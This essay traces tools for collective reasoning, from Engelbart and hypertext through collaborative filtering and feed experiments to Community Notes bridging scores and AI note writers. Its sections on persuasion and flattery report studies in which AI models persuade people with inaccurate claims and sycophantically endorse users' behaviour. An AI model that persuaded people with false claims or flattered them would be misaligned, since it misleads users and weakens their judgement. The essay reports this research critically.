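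Engelbart wanted the people who built the tools to be the first to use them, so that each set of tools would speed up work on the next. He later called this strategy bootstrapping. Ten rounds that each made the builders 10% faster would make them about 2.6 times as fast (1.1¹⁰). However, if builders spend half their time writing and half deciding what to build, even instant writing would only double their speed. To get further, people would have to redesign their methods and training along with the machines, as he recommended.

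In 1968 Douglas Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing. Ordinary word processors now do everything that his imaginary typewriter did. They have changed how people write, but it is hard to say how much they have improved people's reasoning.

### Making criticism easy to find

The people who developed hypertext (text with links readers can follow) hoped to improve how a whole society argues. Marginal Revolution's *The Agorics era at Mercatus and GMU* (2020) illustrates the problem through the example of an imaginary Professor Mistaken, who publishes a persuasive but badly flawed article. Many later articles cite it approvingly. Professor Clearsighted then writes a devastating refutation. Readers of the later articles can trace the citations to Mistaken's article, but nothing in that article can lead them to the refutation.

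K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a solution in *Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge* (1987). He thought that knowledge evolves much as living things do: people produce new ideas, copy them and discard the bad ones in response to criticism. Making criticism easier to find should therefore improve the ideas that survive. Breeden's short review of the paper lists the features Drexler wanted: links that work in both directions, comments on single sentences, a system open to the public, payments to authors, and filters that each reader can set. The following year, in *Toward Hypertext Publishing*, Hanson offered a technical design called LinkText. It addressed practical problems, including how to spread perhaps billions of documents over many computers and how to protect free speech and privacy.

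Hanson also worked for a while on Xanadu, the hypertext project Ted Nelson had started in 1960. By 1994 the Xanadu programmers had much of Drexler's system running on a test server. A critic could attach a comment to an exact phrase without the author's permission, and everyone who read the phrase could find the comment. If the author moved the passage into a new draft, the comment went with it. Important documents would attract many worthless comments, so readers could choose to see only those endorsed by reviewers they trusted.

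Miller and colleagues pointed out that readers could also learn from the lack of a reply. If a large audience has had years to answer an argument and nobody has managed it, the argument is probably a good one. (This works only if competent critics have actually looked. Most pages have no critics because hardly anyone has read them.)

Mark Miller's reason for working on Xanadu was very close to the preparation-first claim, but concerned a different technology. He rejoined the project in 1988 because he was afraid of nanotechnology and thought no individual was clever enough to deal with its dangers. Better media for public debate seemed to him the only hope at the time, though by 1994 he thought there were others.

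### What the Web left out

The World Wide Web gave everyone a cheap way to publish and to link to other people's pages. But its links go only one way, so readers of a page usually never find out that someone has criticised it elsewhere.

Programmers soon tried to fix this. In August 1995, Hanson's *Projects to add "backlinks" to the web* listed about ten attempts. Some needed special browsers, and at least one let authors decide whether links to their critics would appear. A year later, in *Make Finding Web Criticism Easy*, he complained that this kind of veto creates exactly the wrong incentives, since the people with the most to hide can hide it. He proposed a "find critics" button that would use a search engine to find pages that link to the current one and have a word such as "comment" or "response" near the link. He wanted to start with something crude because he thought Xanadu's mistake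 had been trying to work everything out in advance. But he had no time to promote the idea, and a new version of the Netscape browser had already disabled a script that did part of the job.

CritLink, the annotation tool that Bostrom used for the Transhumanist FAQ, came closer. Its developer, who signed himself ping, announced in 1999 that people could annotate web pages, reply to annotations and get an e-mail when a new link to a page appeared. Engelbart's organisation, the Bootstrap Institute, recorded that users could label a link as a comment, a query, support or an issue. The software worked and many people tried it, but too few kept using it to justify maintaining it. A system with few users isn't much use to critics who want an audience or to readers who want good critics.

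Wikipedia implemented more of the plan. Each article has a full history, a way to compare versions, alerts for changes and a list of the articles that link to it. *hypermedia #012* notes that links elsewhere on the Web work in both directions only if the site supports it. But Wikipedia's editors try to agree on a single text, and they argue on a separate page that most readers never open. Readers also can't choose whose criticism to see. User-written notes on misleading social media posts put criticism where people will see it, but the platform decides which notes appear.

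### When a person and an AI work together

Hypertext depended on volunteers to find mistakes, explain them and rate one another's comments. An AI assistant can attempt all of this in seconds, so it might supply the labour that CritLink lacked. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether people do better with an AI assistant's help.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from over 100 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, if a doctor diagnosed 60% of cases correctly, an AI 80%, and the two together 75%, the AI would have helped the doctor, but patients would be better off with the AI alone. On average, when the human was better alone,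 the two together did better than the human, but when the AI was better alone, they did worse than the AI.

The likely reason is that people don't know when to overrule the AI. On a yes-or-no question, overruling it helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who overrules it at random will spoil nine correct answers for every one they fix. To do better than the AI, a person has to be good at spotting its rare mistakes, which is hard for someone who is worse at the subject than the AI.

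More capable AI has not removed the problem. In October 2026 the same team published an analysis covering only generative AI, which writes text or makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. Assisted people did 0.53 standard deviations better than unassisted people, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. People did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in many other ways that could explain this. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Because peer review takes time, most of the experiments probably used models well behind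 the best of late 2026.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without an AI, giving 736 pairs of answers. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected nearly five answers for every one they spoiled. But they were not very good at telling good advice from bad. They took the AI's advice 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and gave up a correct answer about 35% of the time when the AI was wrong.

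*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) reports the best-known trial on work resembling policy analysis. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who had it worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work about 40% better. Another task required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would tend to go wrong. On that task, consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Newer models would probably solve that case easily, but in real policy work analysts aren't told in advance which problems an AI will get wrong.

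### AI for collective reasoning

Some organisations now want to build AI tools to help societies make better decisions. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), which recommends speeding up three kinds of application: tools that help people understand the world, tools that help them cooperate, and tools that address particular dangers, for example by automating safety research. Later design sketches from Forethought include software that would point out manipulative language, trace a claim to its original source and record how reliable each public figure has been. These proposals closely resemble Drexler's plan, except that AI would do much of the critics' work.

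The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start organisations that work on risks from powerful technologies, ran a 12-week fellowship in 2025 for people building such tools. A few related products already have many users, including Elicit, which searches research papers and puts their findings into tables.

Researchers have tested some of the components, including AI forecasters, AI mediators and AI-written notes on social media posts. They have also tested whether an AI can talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. It is much harder to test whether parliaments or company boards make better decisions with these tools, because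 they make few decisions and the results may take years to appear.

### Persuasion without accuracy

An AI that can correct people's false beliefs can also mislead them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how persuasive current models are. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders had qualified through an online persuasion tournament, and others were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

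The table gives the average shift in opinion, compared with people who chatted about a non-political topic, and how many points further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

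During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with less than 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

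The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds.

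Unfortunately, the inaccurate claims went with about as much persuasion as the accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false. This is a serious problem for the Extropians' plan, which assumed that ideas would improve if readers saw more arguments. The people in these experiments saw plenty of arguments and couldn't tell which ones rested on false claims.

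There are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who spent about 14 minutes talking to a stranger, which few voters would do for a campaign. Ordinary political advertising is often misleading too, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. Whether AI persuasion makes the public better informed depends largely on the companies that train the models and the people who instruct them.

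### Flattery and lost skill

Assistants can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Companies that train models on users' ratings therefore risk making them more flattering, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. A minister who consults such a system about a favourite policy may become more confident in it without being better informed.

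People may also lose skills that they stop practising. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so something else may have caused the drop. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) gives stronger evidence, from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Some of them could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never had it.

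### Remedies

In the same trial, another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers. Their practice scores rose even more, by 127%, and they did about as well in the exam as students who had worked without AI. Evidently the students learned less when the AI solved the problems for them.

Similar changes help with checking facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined claims that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. When people saw only the evidence the AI had found, along with search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI judged correctly and did not fall significantly on claims it misjudged. Showing them more, such as the AI's verdict, increased both the benefit when the AI was right and the harm when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a source document.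 People who saw a few relevant passages were as accurate as those who had the whole document, and faster. Those who read an AI's explanation were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which seems to contradict this. Both results make sense if explanations mostly persuade people to follow the AI. That helps when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't help people notice when it is wrong.

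Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to do this with 199 people, such as asking for their own answer first or making them wait. People in these groups followed bad advice less often than those who only received an explanation, but they least liked the systems that worked best. A company competing for users has little reason to sell such an assistant, although a government could require one for its own staff.

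Persuasion is harder to guard against. Forcing AI to write slowly worked in the experiment, but anyone who wanted to persuade the public would avoid the restriction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

A more promising approach is to have AI systems argue against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they could not read. Two AI systems that had read it defended different answers, and software checked whether their quotations were real. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This is quite close to what Drexler wanted, which was to show the best objection next to each claim, with a link to the exact words in dispute. But the questions had known answers,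 and all the evidence was in one short text. In a dispute over whether a new AI system is safe to build, the two sides may not agree on what would count as evidence.

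## How collaborative filtering works and what it became

Before people can weigh two sides of a dispute, they have to find the right articles among thousands of others. By early 1994 this was hard on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards. It had more than 8,000 newsgroups carrying over 100 megabytes a day, and more than 140,000 people had posted in the previous two weeks. Readers could block authors or subjects they found tiresome. They could also stick to groups where a moderator approved every message, but then everyone in the group had to rely on one person's taste.

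In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) proposed sharing the moderator's job among the readers. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5 after reading them, under a pseudonym if they liked. A server then predicted how much each reader would like articles they hadn't seen, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

### Predicting a rating

Suppose three people have rated some articles, and Ann has not yet read the fourth.

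| Reader | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The server first works out how closely Ann agrees with each of the others, using the correlation coefficient:

*w = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]*

Here *a* and *b* are two readers' ratings of an article they have both rated, and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages over all such articles. All three readers average 3 on the first three articles. Ann's ratings differ from her average by 2, 0 and −2, and Cara's by 0, −1 and 1. Multiplying these differences article by article and adding the products gives −2. The squares add up to 8 for Ann and 2 for Cara, so the bottom of the fraction is √(8 × 2), or 4, and the correlation is −0.5. The same calculation for Ann and Ben gives +1, which is perfect agreement.

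The prediction is Ann's own average plus a weighted average of how far the others' ratings of article 4 lie above or below their own averages:

*3 + [1 × (4 − 3) + (−0.5) × (1 − 3)] / (1 + 0.5) = 4.33*

A plain average of Ben's and Cara's ratings would have been 2.5. Using differences from each person's average allows for some readers being harsh and others generous. Resnick and colleagues point out that even someone who thinks 1 is the best mark does no harm, because the correlation is negative and so reverses that person's ratings.

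Ben's rating alone would have given a prediction of 4. Cara's rating raises it to 4.33 because she disliked the article and tends to disagree with Ann. That makes sense for jokes and recipes, but in politics it means that an article moves up Ann's list because her opponents hate it, which is the reverse of bridging-based ranking. The calculation also doesn't factor in whether an article is true. If Ann and Ben share a false belief, the server will recommend articles that support it.

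Three shared articles are far too few to trust a correlation, and real Usenet readers often had little more in common. In a seven-week public trial, users rated as few as 1% or 2% of the articles in busy newsgroups, and more than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively within a couple of weeks. Resnick and colleagues had expected something like this, because rating takes effort and mostly helps other people, so users are tempted to wait for someone else to do it. They also noticed that undeserved early praise gets corrected, because more people read the article and mark it down, but if the first few readers dislike a good article, hardly anyone else will look at it. This bias is awkward for a tool meant to help people find neglected ideas, like the graduate student's in Hanson's example.

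The same paper discusses whether the "global village" would break up into tribes that read only what their own members recommend. It describes some splitting as inevitable and even desirable, since nobody could read everything, and expresses the hope that most people would belong to several groups and carry the best ideas from one to another.

### From pairs of readers to lists of numbers

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. A table of those customers and films would have about 8.5 billion cells, so roughly 99% of them would be empty. Many pairs of customers had rated no films in common.

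The best-known solution is matrix factorisation. A set of lecture slides, *collaborative filtering*, traces its use here to a blog post by Simon Funk during the contest. Koren and Bell, who belonged to the team that won in 2009, describe refined versions. The method gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers, perhaps 50 each, and predicts a rating as follows:

*predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ*

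The first three terms form a baseline: *μ* is the average of all ratings, *bᵤ* is how generous this customer is, and *bᵢ* is how well people in general like this film. The last term multiplies the customer's list *pᵤ* by the film's list *qᵢ*, number by number, and adds up the results. Suppose the overall average is 3.5, the customer rates films 0.2 lower than most people do, and the film scores 0.5 higher than most films. With lists of only two numbers, (1.0, −0.5) for the customer and (0.8, 0.4) for the film, the last term is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The predicted rating is 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 4.4.

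A computer starts with random numbers, predicts a rating that it already has, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this many millions of times, with a small penalty for large numbers so that the lists don't just reproduce the known ratings. Two customers who have never rated the same film can still end up with similar lists, because other people's ratings connect the films they have seen. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for. One of them might turn out to separate action films from romances, but it need not correspond to anything with a name. *Recommender Systems and Collaborative Filtering* (2019), a page of research notes, remarks that people who use these models seem uninterested in interpreting the factors. A company could therefore sort its readers by political outlook without intending to.

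Netflix never used the complete winning system. Its engineers Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained in *Netflix Recommendations* that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the work of installing the system. By then the company was also streaming films, so it could see what people watched and when they stopped.

### What Chislenko expected

Chislenko hoped that filtering would do much more than suggest films. In 1997 he worked at Firefly, a website that recommended music and, according to *RELATIONSHIP TECH*, let its 3 million registered users contact their "taste-neighbors". In his spare time he was writing *Automated Collaborative Filtering and Semantic Transports*, the essay that Bostrom later cited. In a passage he quoted to the Extropians in *TECH*, Chislenko (1997) argued that filters could match people by something other than their interests. A teacher could ask for whatever students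 found too difficult, and a researcher could ask for problems that had puzzled colleagues or received too little attention.

Such filters would need data about documents, people and the relations between them, such as which page replies to which. A companion piece, *Semantic Web vision paper* (Chislenko, 1997), called for open standards to describe these. Companies would then have to compete by processing knowledge well instead of hoarding it. *More on message filtering* (Chislenko, 1999) suggested letting readers subscribe to one another's filters. A newcomer might choose a filter for basic material and leave out anything that certain experienced members had marked as junk. In April 2000, the year he died, Chislenko was looking for partners to build a "topical reputation broker", which would help people decide whom to trust on which subject.

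Trust of this kind is different from shared taste. Ann may enjoy the same articles as Ben but know that he is unreliable on medical questions. GroupLens dealt with part of this problem by keeping separate ratings for each newsgroup, but within each newsgroup it still measured only whether people agreed. To measure reliability, a system needs a record of who turned out to be right, which a betting market produces automatically. Yudkowsky overlooked the distinction in 2001, when he told the Extropians' list that collaborative filtering would take anyone reading a claim to its most popular refutation, which may be a bad one.

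In *JP Barlow, democracy and ACF*, Chislenko (1996) asked whether developers would use collaborative filtering to make "personalized glues" that would keep each person in front of a screen so that they saw more advertisements. He expected developers to chase money as usual, but thought the effects on society would be somewhat beneficial, at least "this time".

He was less worried by the complaint that filters would end lucky discoveries. He replied that readers could set any criteria they liked, including randomness, and would keep their other tools. On the large platforms, however, the company sets the criteria. European law now requires the biggest of them to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, though people have to select it. Since 2023, Bluesky, a much smaller social network, has let its users subscribe to feeds designed by other people, which is quite close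 to Chislenko's 1999 proposal.

### When clicks replaced ratings

Because few people rate things, designers looked for signs of preference in what people already do. Heylighen (2001), in *Collaborative Filtering*, describes the simplest method, which assigns a 1 to every page a visitor has opened and a 0 to every other page, then looks for visitors with similar lists. Amazon was already recommending books based on other customers' purchases. By 1997, the GroupLens researchers had found that predictions based on time spent reading an article were nearly as accurate as those based on explicit ratings.

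So the substitution looked harmless, and on Usenet it probably was, because nobody there earned money from longer reading times and writers had no reason to aim for them. But once a company sells people's attention to advertisers, and publishers know that attention brings them a larger audience, both have reasons to increase reading time in ways readers wouldn't want.

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that ranking videos by how often people click tends to promote misleading ones that viewers soon abandon. YouTube's system therefore predicted how long someone would watch. This addresses misleading titles, but people can still regret videos they spent a long time watching.

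Social networks combine several predictions to rank posts. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of its recommendation code, including the weights it gave to different actions. For each post, a model estimated the probability that a user would take each action, multiplied each probability by its weight and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369. The weight for a reply was the same whether the reply was grateful or furious. The full formula had more terms, but these are enough for an example with invented percentages. A clear explanation of a tax reform that 10% of readers would like and 1% would reply to scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or 0.185. An insulting post about the same reform that only 2% would like but 5% would reply to scores 0.685. Even if one reader in a thousand would report the insulting post, it still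 scores higher than the explanation, at 0.316.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for about 800 users, along with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer its political posts, which they said made them feel worse about the other side.

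Asking people what they want also has problems. When Netflix replaced five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down in 2017, its executives said that customers rated serious documentaries highly and then watched something sillier. Some of those ratings may have reflected what people wished they enjoyed. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This feed contained less anger and hostility but tended to favour posts from the user's own political side, so it might have made people's reading more one-sided.

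### Changing the feed to see what happens

Twitter's users could report how a post made them feel, but not how years of such posts had affected their opinions. Researchers can measure that effect only by changing some people's feeds at random. The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of people who had agreed to take part.

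For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The three-month study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, so the ordinary algorithm had evidently been filtering out some of that content. The researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

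Two companion experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, also ran for three months. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, the same researchers removed every post that a friend had reshared. Users saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount users saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. This did not measurably change any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than about 0.12 standard deviations.

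Leaving the platforms altogether had almost no effect on polarisation either. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid thousands of people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the same election and compared them with people who stayed off for one week. People who left Facebook seemed to know less about the news but also to believe fewer false stories.

Later researchers found ways to work without the companies' help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted a person's X feed. A language model picked out posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign,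 with 1,256 participants. Afterwards they rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers note that Americans' feelings have taken about three years to change by that much.

This contradicts the 2020 results less than it appears to. Answers on such scales typically have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so 2 points would be about 0.1 standard deviations. The study of like-minded sources could have missed an effect of that size. That study also changed whose posts people saw, while the browser extension targeted hostile posts directly.

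For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some of those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative views on several topics, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had introduced users to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept seeing after it was turned off. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

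Feeds can also teach people things. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025), Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. Some followed news organisations, and the rest followed accounts about subjects such as cooking. The news group learned more about current affairs and got better at telling true stories from false ones. The experiment showed people more from sources the researchers had picked, without any sophisticated ranking.

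### Small effects or short experiments?

These results may mean that filtering matters much less than its champions or critics thought. Adults have usually formed their politics over many years, influenced by family, friends and television. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020 concerned politics or civic life, so even a drastic change to the feed altered only a small part of what people heard about the election. If so, better filters would do little to improve public judgement, and the Extropians overrated them.

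Others argue that three months is too short and that changing one person's feed changes too little. A user whose feed became chronological still had friends, journalists and politicians who used the ordinary algorithm and wrote posts to suit it. After Facebook began to reward comments and reshares more heavily in 2018, political parties in Europe complained that the change favoured attacks. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, staff of one Polish party estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%. This is the party's own figure, and the party may have had other reasons for posting more negative material. But an experiment that assigns individual users at random can't detect a change in what parties post, because it affects both groups equally.

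Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, which reduced the untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds by roughly a quarter. Participants in the 2020 experiments who kept the algorithm therefore saw less of it than usual. Most of these experiments also tested only the effect of removing something. If an algorithm changes whom people follow, as the results from X suggest, switching it off for three months won't undo what it did in earlier years.

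Multiplying the 2-point change on X by the number of ten-day periods in a decade would be just as wrong, because people may get used to hostile posts, or the effect may fade within weeks. The experiments do make it seem unlikely that adjusting one person's feed for a few months will transform their politics. Testing the slower effects would mean changing the feeds of whole towns or countries for years, which only the companies that own the platforms can do. Those companies could lose advertising revenue by making feeds less hostile. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, people spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements.

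## Ranking and deliberation that look for agreement between opponents

When people vote on which posts deserve attention, the larger camp usually wins. Suppose 20 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning readers rate two corrections to a political post.

| Correction | Left-leaning readers who find it helpful | Right-leaning readers who find it helpful | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 80% |
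| B | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The two corrections score equally well by a vote or an average rating, although A pleases only one side. Requiring a higher share of the vote doesn't help much, because a camp that is large or organised enough can reach any threshold. Bridging-based ranking promotes items approved by people who usually disagree, so it would put B well ahead of A.

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows the public only the notes that score well enough. The company, then called Twitter, started the programme in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, Birdwatch endorsed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, and outside researchers warned that an organised group could abuse this rule. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues,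 2022), a paper by Twitter researchers, describes the bridging method that replaced this rule.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The method predicts how each volunteer will rate each note, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It is a form of matrix factorisation, like the one behind film recommendations:

*predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ*

The first three terms are again a baseline: the global mean *μ*, the rater's leniency *iᵤ* and the note's own term *iₙ*. The rater and the note each get a single number for viewpoint, *fᵤ* and *fₙ*, instead of the long lists used for films. The scale has zero in the middle, so the product of the two numbers is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The scale matches political leanings fairly closely, although nobody labels the volunteers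 as left or right.

A film website would use the product to recommend films each customer is likely to enjoy, but X uses it to discount partisan support. X judges a note mainly by *iₙ*, the approval that remains after accounting for viewpoint and leniency.

To score the two corrections, let *fᵤ* be +1 for everyone on the left and −1 for everyone on the right, let *μ* be 0.3, and assume that nobody is unusually lenient or harsh. For A, the prediction should be 1 on the left and 0 on the right:

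*0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1*

*0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0*

Adding the two equations gives *iₙ* = 0.2, so *fₙ* = 0.5. For B, the prediction should be 0.8 on both sides, so *iₙ* = 0.5 and *fₙ* = 0. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for *iₙ* at 0.40, so Twitter would have shown B and not A.

If nobody on the right had rated A, the only equation would be *iₙ + fₙ* = 0.7, and any split between the two would fit. The method chooses the split that minimizes a penalty on large numbers, 0.15 × *iₙ*² + 0.03 × *fₙ*². This makes *fₙ* five times *iₙ* and gives A a score of only about 0.12. A note therefore can't get through on the unanimous support of one side, however many people on that side rate it.

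In the 2022 version, notes that score −0.08 or below count as unhelpful, and those between the two thresholds need more ratings. The computer then repeats the calculation without the volunteers whose early ratings matched the first result less than 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the same threshold of 0.4 and a second condition, that *fₙ* must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X has since added separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and now requires a minimum surplus of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones, as Andreou and Sirivianos explain in *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly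 Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in practice a note needs about 10 ratings before X will show it.

### What the notes do to misleading posts

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys and on Twitter. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging method were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw only the post. In the Twitter experiment, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Republicans, who were more suspicious of fact-checkers, rated notes chosen by the bridging method about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by older methods, while Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful.

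Outside researchers have found similar or larger effects. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and others, in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and one by Chuai and others, in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The odds that authors would delete their own posts roughly doubled.

These benefits begin only when the note appears, and by then many people have already seen the post. Truong and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that it typically takes 10.4 hours for someone to write a note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026), which uses newer data on health posts, finds that each stage takes about six or seven hours. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts when a note arrives, halving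 the remaining reposts reduces the total by only 10%.

Most notes never appear. Up to January 2025, X had published 8.3% of them. The share was 10.85% in the June 2026 data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, but they left out notes with fewer than five ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the displayed notes it examined later disappeared as new ratings came in, more often when they concerned health or politics. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in the number of misleading posts that people wrote after a note had corrected them.

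### AI writers and other platforms

X has tried to get more notes sooner by letting AI systems write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them, and X adopted this arrangement. Anyone can now connect an AI writer, which must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily quota depends on how raters judge its notes, up to a maximum of 500.

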